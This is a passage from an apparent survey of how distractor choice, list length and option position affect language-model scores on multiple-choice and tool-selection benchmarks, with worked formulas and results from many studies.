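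The shared list is meant to make elimination harder by mixing each question's distractors with the right answers to other questions. With no answers deleted, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 3 points lower with the shared list than on ordinary multiple choice, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 24 points lower. Eltahir and colleagues call this difference "elimination credit". That name is a little too strong, because a model that never eliminates options but sometimes misjudges them will also make more mistakes when it has twenty to consider.

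### Choosing between candidates that may all be wrong

Some working systems also have to choose among options that may all be wrong. GRACE, a system for answering questions about tables of data, has several copies of a language model write and run programs in parallel. A judge, also a language model, then picks the best result or rejects them all, in which case the copies try again.

*GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) checked 263 of the judge's decisions against the known answers. In 204 cases at least one result was right, and the judge picked a right one 86.3% of the time. In the other 59 every result was wrong, and the judge accepted one of them 53 times and rejected them all only 6 times (10.2%).

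This judge would score 86% on a selection benchmark built from the 204 cases. In use, it was right in 66.9% of its decisions, mostly because some cases had no right result to select. The 86% is also only about five points better than picking at random, which would have succeeded in about 81% of the 204 cases because most of the results on offer were right.

A rejection triggers another attempt, so when the judge accepts a wrong answer, the system loses the chance to find a right one.

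### When several options are right

A "select all that apply" question can have several right options, so the model has to judge each option and decide how many to select, rather than just pick the best one. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,604 such questions, which ask, for example, which kinds of abuse an online comment contains or which topics a news story covers. Each question has between 3 and 16 options, and the instructions state that at least two are right.

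Suppose that A, B, C and D are right and a model chooses A, B and E. *SATA-BENCH* scores this in several ways:

- Exact match is 0, because the model's set differs from the right one.
- Precision, the share of its choices that are right, is 2/3.
- Recall, the share of right options that it chose, is 2/4.
- The Jaccard index, which divides the number of right choices by the number of options in either set, is 2/5.
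- The count difference is −1, because it chose three options and four were right.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact-match score of the 27 models tested, at 41.8%, with 87.5% precision and 81.2% recall. Non-expert humans scored 17.9% on exact match. Exact match understates how well models judge individual options, because one error makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judged each of eight options correctly about 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 43% of the time.

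Most models chose too few options. Llama 3.1 70B tied for the highest precision, 89.6%, but on average it chose about one option too few per question, and it chose exactly the right set only 17.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues suspect that models choose too few options because they are trained and tested mainly on questions with one right answer.

In a further experiment with three models, telling the models how many options were right raised the average exact-match score from 33% to 54%. With that number, a model can rank the options and take that many from the top, much as it does on an ordinary selection benchmark. Asking about each option separately raised precision slightly, but the models left out more right options and exact match fell to 30.5%.

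Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, found a similar problem in three decision models: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. These models return probabilities that add up to 1 across the list, so two equally good options could get 0.5 each. For a question about which of two tennis players was older, the models were told to choose every passage that supported the answer. Two of the ten passages were needed, one with each player's date of birth. All three models gave one of these passages more than 0.90 and the other less than 0.10.

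The second passage may have seemed less relevant, so Munot also gave the models five identical copies of a right option. The average gap between the highest and lowest copy still ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. On most of the datasets, the two models with the largest gaps nearly always favoured the first copy.

To recover all the right options, Munot accepted every option above a probability threshold, trying every threshold and keeping the best one for each model and dataset. This recovered exactly the right set in only 34–64% of cases, although the models ranked all the right options above all the wrong ones in 52–85%. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option did worse in eight of nine comparisons. When no option was right, Jev and d1 still chose one every time, with an average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87.

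## How does the choice of wrong options change the score?

A test-writer can make a question easy or hard by changing only the wrong options. Suppose an agent has to choose the right tool for moving a dentist appointment to Friday. If the wrong options are a calculator, a web browser and a currency converter, the agent only has to notice which tool is for calendars. If the wrong options instead create, delete and list calendar events, it has to work out what moving an appointment involves. Both lists have four options, so the correction for chance is the same for both and doesn't account for the difference in difficulty.

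### Where wrong options come from

The easiest method is to draw wrong options at random from a pool. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), which converts free-response benchmarks to multiple choice, uses the answers to other questions in the same benchmark. One question asks for a European country, but none of its random wrong options is a place, so a model can reject them all without knowing any geography. For two of the benchmarks, the researchers therefore also had a Llama model write plausible wrong answers.

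Taking all the options from the same domain removes this giveaway. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) turns records of agents' work into multiple-choice questions. To test whether a model can find a bug, it offers the faulty piece of code alongside other pieces of the same file. A model can't reject any of these by topic, though it may still see that a piece is unrelated to the reported fault. Other questions ask for the next step in a repair and use later steps from the same repair as distractors. These steps make sense but come too early, and a model might reject one because it mentions something the agent hasn't found yet.

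A stricter method is to use wrong options that closely resemble the correct answer. *ToolSense* (2026) samples tools from a large catalogue and, for each one, finds the 13 others with the most similar descriptions. Eliminating options by topic then hardly helps, but one of the similar tools may do the job just as well as the correct one.

Other models' mistakes are also a good source of wrong options. For questions about fixing bugs, Qin and colleagues had several language models write repairs and kept the ones that failed. These repairs are likely to look plausible because a model produced them as attempts to fix the bug, and a program can check that they don't work. A model much stronger than the ones that wrote them may be less likely to choose them.

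Qin and colleagues also make wrong options by altering correct answers. They reorder the steps for installing a piece of software, leave one out or add a redundant one. A model could then find the right plan without knowing anything about the software, by picking the option most similar to all the others. Suppose the right plan is ABCDE and the wrong options are BACDE, ABCE and ABCDEX. Each wrong option is one change away from the right plan but two changes away from the other wrong options.

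Many test-makers now ask a language model to write the wrong options. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that different models wrote wrong options that resembled each other but not the ones people had written for the same questions. Style can therefore reveal which options a model wrote. MMLU-Pro's makers used GPT-4 Turbo to extend MMLU's four options to ten. A model that could spot the six additions could rule them out and guess among the original four, which would score 25% on average instead of 10%.

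Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier to pick the correct answer from the options alone. In one MMLU-Pro question it got right, the correct option is much longer than the others. In another, the correct option is 0 with no unit, while the other nine all have the unit J/K. The same kind of classifier scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU whose questions and options were all written by a language model, compared with 39% on the real MMLU. But a model may need training to find such cues, since most of the models that Raman and colleagues prompted, without training them, did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU when given only the options.

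Model-written distractors can work well if people choose among them. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. People marked in advance the distractors they considered strongest, and most of those were written by language models. Models gave these distractors a higher probability than the true answer about two thirds of the time.

Human exam writers often base wrong options, or distractors, on mistakes that students make, such as forgetting to count both ends of a list. They can then check how many candidates choose each one. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites guidelines that about 5% of candidates should choose each distractor, unless more than 90% answer correctly. If two of the three distractors in a four-option question attract nobody, the question effectively has only two options. *Structure-Aware Modeling of Multiple-Choice Questions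 Improves Automatic Difficulty Estimation* (2026) found that programs predict a question's difficulty better when given the distractors along with the question and correct answer. But language models can make different mistakes from students, so a distractor that misleads students may not mislead a model.

### The same requests with harder distractors

The clearest way to measure the effect of the wrong options is to replace them and keep everything else the same. Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, did this with 400 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use that marks one tool as correct for each request. The lists had 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 tools, with 80 requests for each length.

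In the first version, the wrong tools were random draws from all the tools in the benchmark. The second version kept the same requests and list lengths but used wrong tools whose names and descriptions overlapped most with the correct tool's in their distinctive words. Li left out near-duplicates, tools with a similarity of 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity between the wrong tools and the correct tool rose from 0.01 to 0.22.

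Li tested two decision models, Jev and Laya, and used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an ordinary language model, as a reference:

| System | Random distractors | Nearest neighbours | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 99.5% | 84.5% | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.5% | 83.0% | 15.5 |
| Laya | 84.0% | 54.0% | 30.0 |

The ranking didn't change, but Jev's lead over Laya roughly doubled, from 15.5 points to 30.5. A developer who saw only the first column might have accepted Laya's lower score because anyone can download and run the model. The second column makes that choice look much worse for a system with many similar tools.

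Much of the fall came from requests for which the tool marked correct was not the only valid one. Li had DeepSeek list every tool that could carry out each request. With random distractors, the marked tool was the only valid one for 96.3% of requests. With nearest neighbours, that share dropped to 70.2%, and DeepSeek listed another valid tool for 19.8%. On the 281 requests with a single valid tool, Jev scored 98.9% and Laya 61.6%.

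These figures imply that Jev got only about half of the other 119 requests right, which is roughly what one would expect if it often chose between two suitable tools and the benchmark accepted only one. Jev's score therefore fell almost entirely because of the benchmark's labels, while Laya did have trouble telling similar tools apart.

The 98.9% may be slightly too high, though. DeepSeek, which was used as the filter, scored only 83.0% with similar tools. If it mistook an unsuitable tool for a valid one, the request dropped out of the comparison, and Jev might have made the same mistake on that request. Li acknowledges that using a language model as the filter may favour systems that judge as language models do.

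Part of Laya's difficulty is that all the options must share 192 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50 tools, only about four tokens of each description fit. That may be enough to tell a calendar from a calculator, but not to distinguish two calendar tools. On lists of 50, Laya scored 53.8% with random distractors and 31.3% with similar ones.

*Mem2ActBench* (2026), a test of agents' long-term memory, shows the same effect on shorter lists. Accuracy at selecting the tool was 94.5% with only the correct tool available and 93.5% with four random tools added. Adding one similar tool instead reduced it to 78%, and adding four similar tools reduced it to 69.75%. If some of these similar tools could also have done the job, as in Li's test, part of the drop came from the benchmark marking usable tools as wrong.

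### When the search misses the right option

In many working systems, a search program goes through everything available and passes a shortlist to the model. The distractors are whatever wrong options the program finds, not ones a person chose, and the shortlist may not include the right option.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* using Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on websites. At each step, the model chooses which page element to use next, such as a button or a text field. It sees only a pool of up to 16 or 64 elements that a search program has retrieved.

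The researchers tested the same 1,312 steps with both pool sizes and did not add the right element when the search had missed it. The pool of 16 contained a right element on 935 steps (71%), and the pool of 64 on 1,127 (86%). They measured accuracy on those steps alone and on all 1,312. These are the results for the best trained model that read all the options together and the best that scored them separately:

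| Pool size | How the model scored the options | Accuracy when the pool held a right element | Accuracy on all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Together | 26.3% | 18.8% |
| 16 | Separately | 23.2% | 16.5% |
| 64 | Together | 15.3% | 13.1% |
| 64 | Separately | 16.4% | 14.1% |

The last column is the accuracy in the column before it, multiplied by the share of pools that held a right element. For the first row, 26.3% of 71% is about 18.8%.

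If the researchers had inserted the missing elements by hand, the test would not have shown that on 377 steps the pool of 16 contained no right choice. A perfect chooser would have scored 100% on that test, but at most 71% in use. The test would also have missed the main benefit of a bigger pool. Going from 16 elements to 64 made the search find the right element more often but made the model choose less accurately, and a test that always supplies the right element can measure only the drop in accuracy.

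The search program had ranked the inserted element below the others, so it may look less relevant to the task. A model trained on such lists could learn the shortcut of choosing the option that seems out of place.

Test-makers often ensure that the correct option is on the list. *ToolSense* builds each pool from a chosen tool and its 13 nearest neighbours, then generates requests whose answers must be in the pool. By contrast, *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reports that on ToolBench, which has 3,251 tools, a shortlist of five contained the right tool for only 64.7% of requests, so even a model that always chose correctly from those shortlists would fail on more than a third of requests.

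### Scoring options separately or together

Li and colleagues mainly asked whether a model should see all the options at once. They trained several versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on the same examples. Some read the whole list. Others read the request with one option at a time and gave each option a score. A third type also read the options one at a time, but then passed the results through a small network that could compare them.

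On three tests of tool selection, the best model that was given the whole list beat the best model that scored options separately, but always by less than three points. When the tools had similar descriptions, the two models scored 76.7% and 74.8%, respectively. The third type of model did not consistently beat separate scoring.

On a collection of other decisions, models scored 62.6% when they scored each action separately and 41.6% when they saw the whole list. Much of this gap came from a video game that offered the same seven actions at every step, where the same action was nearly always correct. The models that scored actions separately chose it 89.5% of the time, while those that saw the whole list never did. This difference probably reflects how the whole-list models handled answer letters more than the value of comparing options.

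A model that scores each option separately can't use shortcuts that depend on comparing options, such as picking the odd one out or noticing that two options mean the same thing. It can still reject an implausible option. Separate scoring did almost as well on tool selection, which suggests that a model can get most of the marks on those tests without comparison shortcuts.

Some problems do require comparing the options. Suppose the task is to choose the tool with the median fee. If the fees are 10, 20 and 30, the answer is 20, but if the 30 becomes a 5, the answer is 10. A model that scores options separately can't get both right, because it would have to rank 20 above 10 in the first list and below it in the second. A model that reads all the options can still do poorly without training on problems that require comparison. It got 35.7% of such questions right with ordinary training, and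 81.3% when these problems made up one tenth of its training. The fees in the test questions were outside the range used in those training problems.

### How random distractors can reverse a ranking

Research on recommender systems, which suggest items such as films or products, shows that random distractors can even make the worse system score higher. To test a recommender, researchers hide an item that a user liked and see how high the system ranks it. Ranking a whole catalogue can be slow, so many researchers have ranked the hidden item against a small random sample instead. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) reports that the original test of one well-known system used 100 random items.

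Krichene and Rendle explain what can go wrong in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, a short version of their 2020 paper. Suppose that, in a catalogue of 10,000 items, system A always ranks the right item 100th, while system B ranks it first for one user in five and 5,000th for everyone else. If each user is shown only one suggestion, A is never right and B is right for 20% of users.

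Now suppose a researcher ranks the right item against 99 random ones. System A places 99 of the other 9,999 items above the right one, so each random draw has about a 1% chance of being one of them. The chance that none of the 99 draws is one of them, which would put the right item first, is

(1 − 99/9,999)^99 ≈ 0.37.

System A now appears to be right for 37% of users. System B still scores about 20%, because for its other users it ranks half the catalogue above the right item, and a sample of 99 will almost certainly include some of that half. System A therefore scores higher on the test, even though it is never right in use.

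Repeating the test with new samples doesn't help, because A's expected score is higher. In an experiment with real film ratings, Krichene and Rendle found that the worst recommender would have scored best on measures that emphasise the top of the ranking.

They propose estimating the item's rank in the whole catalogue. If the catalogue has n items and the right one ranks s-th against m random items, the estimate is

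1 + (n − 1)(s − 1)/m.

In the example, second place in the sample becomes about 102nd in the catalogue. Converting ranks this way identifies the better system more often, but the estimates are noisy and coarse. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) points out that a sample of 100 from 10,000 items can only locate an item to within about 1% of the catalogue, so System A's 100th place can look identical to a true first place. Krichene and Rendle recommend avoiding sampling wherever possible.

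Using random tools as the wrong options can reverse the order of the systems, though it did not in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*. The risk is greatest when one system is good at rejecting poor options and another is better at choosing among good ones.

### Filtering out the giveaways

Some test-makers generate many wrong options and keep the ones that a program can't distinguish from real answers. *SWAG* (2018) introduced this method, called adversarial filtering. Each of its questions describes a moment in a video and offers four possible next events, one taken from the video's captions and three written by a language model.

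In each round of filtering, classifiers train on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones. The program then replaces the generated endings that the classifiers easily identify in the rest of the data, and divides the data differently for the next round. *SWAG*'s classifiers used differences in style, such as length and the use of common words, and their accuracy fell from 60% to near chance.

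Google's language model BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG despite the filtering. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT still scored 74.8% when trained only on the endings, and 60.4% when the words in each ending were also shuffled. The filter had removed the differences between human and generated endings that its own classifiers could detect, but BERT could detect others. When the researchers filtered SWAG's generated endings with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy never fell below about 75%. The generated text was so unlike human writing that BERT could usually tell the two apart, whichever endings the filter selected.

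For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues therefore used a better text generator, OpenAI's first GPT, to write the wrong options, and used BERT to filter them. BERT then scored 47.3% and people 95.6%. The researchers expected to have to repeat the process as models improved.

HellaSwag stayed in use long after models had overtaken BERT. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the benchmark's 10,042 validation questions. The model found utterly implausible wording in the wrong options of 85.1% of the questions, including a recommendation to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". It also found language errors in 24.1% of the right answers and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong options. Each set contains three options, so if errors were independent and equally likely in each, about 32% of individual wrong options would have one.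 The difference in language quality is therefore smaller than it first appears, but a model can still use it to pick the right answer.

Through their company, PleIAs, several of the same researchers had also released *GoldenSwag* (2025), a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag with about 1,530 questions. Yet Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored higher on its options (93%) than on the full HellaSwag's (87%), so the cleanup made the benchmark easier for a model that could learn its patterns.

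One possible reason is that cleaning makes the questions more alike. Chizhov and colleagues warn that strict filtering would remove most of HellaSwag's video captions and leave mainly how-to articles. A classifier may learn to tell real endings from generated ones more easily when all the texts are of one kind.

Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions, which shows that removing the odd-one-out trick left plenty of other cues. They also count this version as a failed repair. Corrected for chance, however, their classifier's score is 0.66, compared with the 0.74 that TurnTrout's decision tree could in theory reach on the old version. The new version therefore looks slightly better, but the two methods differ too much for a fair comparison.

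### When a hard distractor is also right

Adversarial filtering tends to keep distractors that are also correct, because a generated ending that fits the context is hard to tell from the real one. On HellaSwag's video captions, people at first chose the intended ending only 60% of the time. Zellers and colleagues had crowd workers rate the endings, replaced generated ones that seemed realistic, and kept the questions on which workers agreed most. People's accuracy rose to 94%, and BERT's rose too, so some of the original difficulty had come from unfair questions. Even after this, Gemini labelled 8.0% of HellaSwag's validation questions as having more than one correct option.

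Harder distractors are more likely to be invalid. In *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation* (2025), a study of fill-in-the-gap questions, an expert English speaker judged 8.4% of the hard distractors invalid, compared with 5.0% of the original ones and 1.0% of the easy ones. A common reason for rejecting a distractor is that it also fits the gap. If each distractor's validity is independent of the others', about 23% of questions with three hard distractors would contain at least one invalid option, compared with 3% of those with three easy ones.

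A distractor can closely resemble the correct option and still be fair, as long as someone who knows the subject can say what would go wrong if the model chose it. If the task is to move an appointment and the correct option is a tool that edits calendar events, a tool that creates events is a fair distractor because using it would leave the old booking in place. A second editing tool would not be fair, because it could also move the appointment.

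Some kinds of distractor are easy to confirm as wrong. A failed bug fix, for example, leaves the bug in place. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) asks models to find the one sentence with an error, so its distractors, whether from the easy pool or the full one, only need to be correct sentences. A plan altered to make it wrong is harder to confirm, because it may still work if the change only omits an optional step or swaps two independent ones. Qin and colleagues ask for the best plan rather than the only workable one and have people check the questions. But a model gets no credit for picking a slightly worse plan, even if that plan would work.

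A benchmark can avoid this by accepting every suitable option, as Mind2Web does when more than one element on a page would work. Someone has to find all the suitable options first, though, and more distractors need checking when they are close to the key.

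## How does the number of options change the score?

A test-writer can also make a question harder by lengthening the list. With a hundred options, blind guessing succeeds 1% of the time. A longer list should make elimination less useful too, unless the model can rule out nearly all the added options.

### When a longer list weakens elimination

The earlier elimination formula assumed that a model discards a fixed number of distractors. Suppose instead that it discards a fixed share f of them, however many there are. When it doesn't know the answer, it guesses among the key and the remaining (1 − f)(N − 1) distractors. Its expected accuracy is

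A = k + (1 − k)/(1 + (1 − f)(N − 1)),

where k is again the share of answers it knows. For a model that knows 40% of the answers and discards two thirds of the distractors, this gives:

| Options (N) | Distractors left | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 33 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

With 100 options, the score is a good estimate of what the model knows, but only if f doesn't rise with N. If a test-writer adds six distractors to four-option questions, and they are so weak that the model discards them all, it still has to guess between the key and one rival, and its accuracy stays at 0.70. Its chance-corrected score, which was already inflated, rises from 0.60 to 0.67 because the correction now assumes a chance level of 10%.

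Weak distractors are common even in professional exams. *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* examined 480 medical questions with four distractors each. On average, only 1.82 of the four attracted at least 5% of candidates. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* cites a meta-analysis by Rodriguez that concluded three options are best in most settings.

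The formula also assumes that a model always finds an answer it knows, however long the list. If a long list makes the model overlook answers it knows, its score can fall below k.

*MMLU-Pro* is the best-known attempt to improve a benchmark by adding answer options. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) increased MMLU's four options to ten, partly because they suspected that having only three distractors let models use shortcuts. Scores fell by 16 to 33 points. But they also removed 5,886 questions that at least five of eight small models could answer and added harder university-level problems, so the effect of the extra options can't be separated from the effect of the harder questions.

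Some experiments change the number of options but keep the same questions. *SinhalaMMLU* (2025) removed one random distractor from five-option questions in Sri Lankan school exams, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 6.0 points and GPT-4o's by 5.5. Blind guessing can't explain gains this large, since even a model that guessed on every question would gain only 5 points, from 20% to 25%. The models would probably have chosen some of the removed distractors.

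On school mathematics problems, by contrast, *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (2025) found no significant difference in scores between 5 and 11 options for GPT-4o and the Llama models. If a model can calculate the answer, extra wrong options should make little difference.

The quality of the distractors can matter more than their number. Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *Defining and Evaluating Decision and Composite Risk in Language Models*, replaced the distractors in four commonsense benchmarks to make lists of 5, 10 and 15 options. With five options and random distractors, GPT-3.5 Turbo and an older model, RoBERTa, often scored higher than on the original questions, even though some of the original questions had only two options. When the distractors came from similar questions, five options were enough to lower nearly all the scores.

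In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), models trained on multiple choice generally did best when the test lists were about as long as the training lists. A model may therefore lose points on a list of a hundred options partly because it rarely saw lists that long in training.

### Finding one misspelt sentence among a hundred

Lee and Son, in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list. They used the same 30 incorrect sentences throughout and varied the number of options from 4 to 100. For each incorrect sentence and list length, they ran 1,000 trials, each with new distractors in a new random order. Three spell checkers all had to pass every distractor and flag every incorrect sentence.

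The distractors came from one of two pools. The Easy pool contained only the simpler half of the sentences, judged mainly by length and grammatical complexity. The Full pool contained all of them.

| Model | Easy, N = 4 | Easy, N = 100 | Full, N = 4 | Full, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 56.6% |
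| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 98.9% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 21.2% |
| EXAONE-4.0 | 99.8% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 14.0% |

Tests with long lists show differences between models that tests with short lists miss. On the Easy pool, EXAONE, a model from LG, scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash with four options but 27 points lower with a hundred. On the Full pool, HyperCLOVAX, from the Korean company Naver, led A.X-4.0, from SK Telecom, with four options but trailed it by 35 points with a hundred. In both cases, a developer who relied on the four-option scores would have picked the worse model for searching long lists.

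To summarise each fall, Lee and Son define a Bubble Index:

Bubble Index = 1 − C₁₀₀/(C₄ + 0.000001),

where C₄ and C₁₀₀ are the chance-corrected scores with 4 and 100 options. The tiny added number only prevents division by zero. An index of 0 means that the corrected score didn't change, and an index of 1 means that it fell to chance. For EXAONE on the Full pool, the index is 1 − 0.1314/0.7492, or about 0.82. For Gemini 3 Pro it is 0.13. (An appendix gives Gemini's accuracy with 100 options as 82.7% instead of 85.7%, which would raise its index to about 0.16.)

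Each sentence had 1,000 trials, so the random choice of distractors hardly affects these results. The small number of targets adds more uncertainty. If the 30 target errors are treated as a sample of all the errors the test might have used, the 95% interval for the corrected score with 100 options is 0.04 to 0.23 for EXAONE and 0.77 to 0.94 for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap between the models is clearly real, but their exact scores are less certain.

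The Easy pool may also contain a shortcut. The incorrect sentences came from the full range of difficulty, so some may have been longer and more complex than any of the distractors. A model could have selected these sentences by their length and complexity without detecting the error.

### How far would a score fall without any shortcut?

Lee and Son argue that long lists reveal a model's true competence, which they define as "the ability to deterministically identify the correct option amid heavy interference". They attribute the higher scores on short lists partly to shortcuts. But a score can also fall steeply as the list grows when a model uses no shortcut and its ability stays the same.

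Suppose a model prefers the key to any single distractor with odds of 13 to 1. It would be right 93% of the time with two options. If all the distractors compete equally, its odds of choosing the key from a list of N options are 13 to N − 1. This gives an accuracy of 81% with four options and 12% with a hundred, close to EXAONE's 81.2% and 14.0%.

This model's Bubble Index would be 0.86, higher than EXAONE's, although its ability to compare two sentences hasn't changed. The longer list gives it 99 chances to prefer a wrong sentence instead of three. The elimination formula gives the same scores for a model that knows no answers and discards twelve thirteenths of the distractors. Accuracy at different list lengths therefore can't distinguish between the two models.

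Research on human perception uses a similar idea. *Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?* gives a standard formula for choosing a target from N alternatives:

P = ∫ Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x − s) dx.

Each option produces a noisy signal, and the target's is stronger by s on average. The observer is right when the target's signal is the strongest. Φ(x) is the probability that a distractor's signal is below x, and φ(x − s) is the probability density of the target's signal at x. With s = 2, the formula gives an accuracy of 92% with two options, 82% with four and about 32% with a hundred. *ASTEROID*, a study of a depth-perception test, adjusts for this effect when comparing results from two-option and four-option tests.

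So the expected fall depends on how the options compete. Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, measured this for the decision model Laya by adding options one at a time to the same questions. They fitted the formula

log(odds of being right) = a − c log(N − 1),

where a sets the model's accuracy with two options and c measures how quickly its odds fall. If all distractors compete equally, c is 1. For Laya it was between 0.68 and 0.88, so accuracy fell somewhat more slowly than in the 13-to-1 example, probably because a few confusing distractors did most of the damage.

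A formula fitted to lists of up to six options predicted Laya's accuracy on lists of 7 to 12 to within 0.6 points on average. The formula was much less accurate on a list of 35 options drawn from five different sets of labels. Khan and colleagues also asked Laya to compare the key with each distractor separately. The share of lists on which Laya chose the key in every comparison was within 4.7 points of its accuracy on the longest lists. Laya's mistakes on pairs can therefore explain most of the fall in its accuracy as lists grew longer.

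The simple rule, with c = 1, can serve as a rough yardstick for the Korean test. Going from 4 options to 100 should divide a model's odds of being right by 33. Calculated from the unrounded scores, this gives:

| Model and pool | Expected, N = 100 | Measured, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Full | 72% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Full | 52% | 71.7% |
| A.X-4.0, Full | 20% | 56.6% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think, Full | 27% | 21.2% |
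| EXAONE-4.0, Full | 12% | 14.0% |
| EXAONE-4.0, Easy | 95% | 71.4% |

Three models' scores fell much less than the rule predicts. These models may have recognised some of the 30 errors reliably, whatever else was on the list, which would keep their averages up. HyperCLOVAX did a little worse than expected on the Full pool, and EXAONE did much worse on the Easy pool. Since a mixture of easy and hard targets should make the average fall more slowly than the rule predicts, even EXAONE's result on the Full pool may partly reflect extra difficulty with long lists.

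### Up to 640 options

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) found that adding options lowered scores on a wider range of tasks. They tested open models with 5 to 160 options on tasks that included choosing a diagnosis from hospital records (MIMIC) and finding a relevant passage for a question (HotpotQA). On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, going from 5 options to 160 lowered Phi-4-mini's score from 88.0% to 28.7%, Llama 3.1 8B's from 95.3% to 62.2%, and Qwen3-30B's from 99.3% to 91.2%. Asking models to reason in writing or criticise their first choice didn't stop the decline.

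Stronger models also lost accuracy, though more slowly. On MIMIC, GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. At 640 options, the three open models scored between 0% and 9%.

Llama scored above the 34% that the same yardstick would predict on HotpotQA, and GPT-5.4 scored above the predicted 62% on MIMIC with 160 options, so these drops are less dramatic than they look.

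Lin and colleagues attribute the decline partly to what they call gold-margin collapse. For each list, they subtracted the strongest distractor's log-probability from the key's. This margin shrank as the list grew and became negative for some models. The key's log-probability dropped sharply while the strongest distractor's stayed fairly stable, so they conclude that the margin shrinks because models lose confidence in the right answer, not because the distractors become stronger competitors.

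The scores don't show whether the key becomes less probable relative to each distractor as options are added. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so new options tend to lower the probability of every option already there. The strongest of 159 distractors can therefore have the same probability as the strongest of four only if it is a stronger distractor. Khan and colleagues tracked one distractor and found that Laya's preference for the key over it grew as they added others. Laya is a different kind of model, but its results show that the key's probability can fall relative to the strongest distractor's without falling relative to each distractor's.

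### Choosing from the top of the list

Position effects can explain some of what the yardstick doesn't. In the Korean test with 100 options from the Full pool, the target was equally likely to be in any position, but HyperCLOVAX chose one of the first 20 sentences about 71% of the time and EXAONE about 60% of the time. Gemini's choices were spread much more evenly.

Lee and Son measure how much a model favors the first ten positions by taking the share of its answers that fall there and subtracting the share of targets there. The difference was 53 percentage points for HyperCLOVAX and 31 for EXAONE, but less than 3 for the other models. At least 53% of HyperCLOVAX's answers must therefore have been wrong, because they fell in the first ten positions when the target was elsewhere.

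It is less clear whether the preference for options near the top of the list causes the errors or results from them. A model that can't find the misspelt sentence still has to choose one, and may choose from the top. But a model may also stop comparing carefully before the end of the list, and miss an error it would have recognised in a shorter one.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that an option's position affects how often models choose it. They kept the distractors the same and moved only the correct option. The later it appeared, the less often Llama 3.1 8B chose it, and this effect grew with the length of the list. On MIMIC with 160 options, Llama picked 81% of its answers from the first fifth of the list. When the researchers reversed the numbering, giving the first option the highest number, models still favoured the early options, so they were not just choosing low numbers.

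Option order can affect scores even when there are only ten options. On MMLU-Pro, Nowak and colleagues found that many models scored highest with the options in their original order, and that even small changes in the correct answer's position lowered scores substantially. They attribute this to position bias, though models trained on the benchmark could also have memorized the original order.

### Is it the options or just the amount of text?

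Adding options also lengthens the prompt, which on the Full pool averaged 285 tokens with four options and 3,084 with 100. To test whether length explained the results, Lee and Son added irrelevant text, such as an article about astronomy or rows of symbols, which brought the four-option prompts to about 1,900–2,700 tokens. The general pattern of results barely changed, so they conclude that models struggle mainly with comparing the options. The exception was HyperCLOVAX, whose accuracy on the Easy pool with 100 options fell by up to 48 points when the English version of the astronomy text was added, depending on whether the text came before or after the question.

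Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of filler. Averaged over the different amounts, this changed each model's accuracy by less than 7 points, and on HotpotQA two of the three models improved slightly. Making the distractors longer also had no consistent effect.

These controls rule out the simplest explanation, that models fail on any long prompt. They don't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of comparing options, because a model can ignore filler but has to read every option. The filler used by Lin and colleagues included a statement that it contained nothing relevant to the question. It was also shorter than the real lists, which brought the average prompt to 14,435 tokens on HotpotQA and 18,642 on MIMIC.

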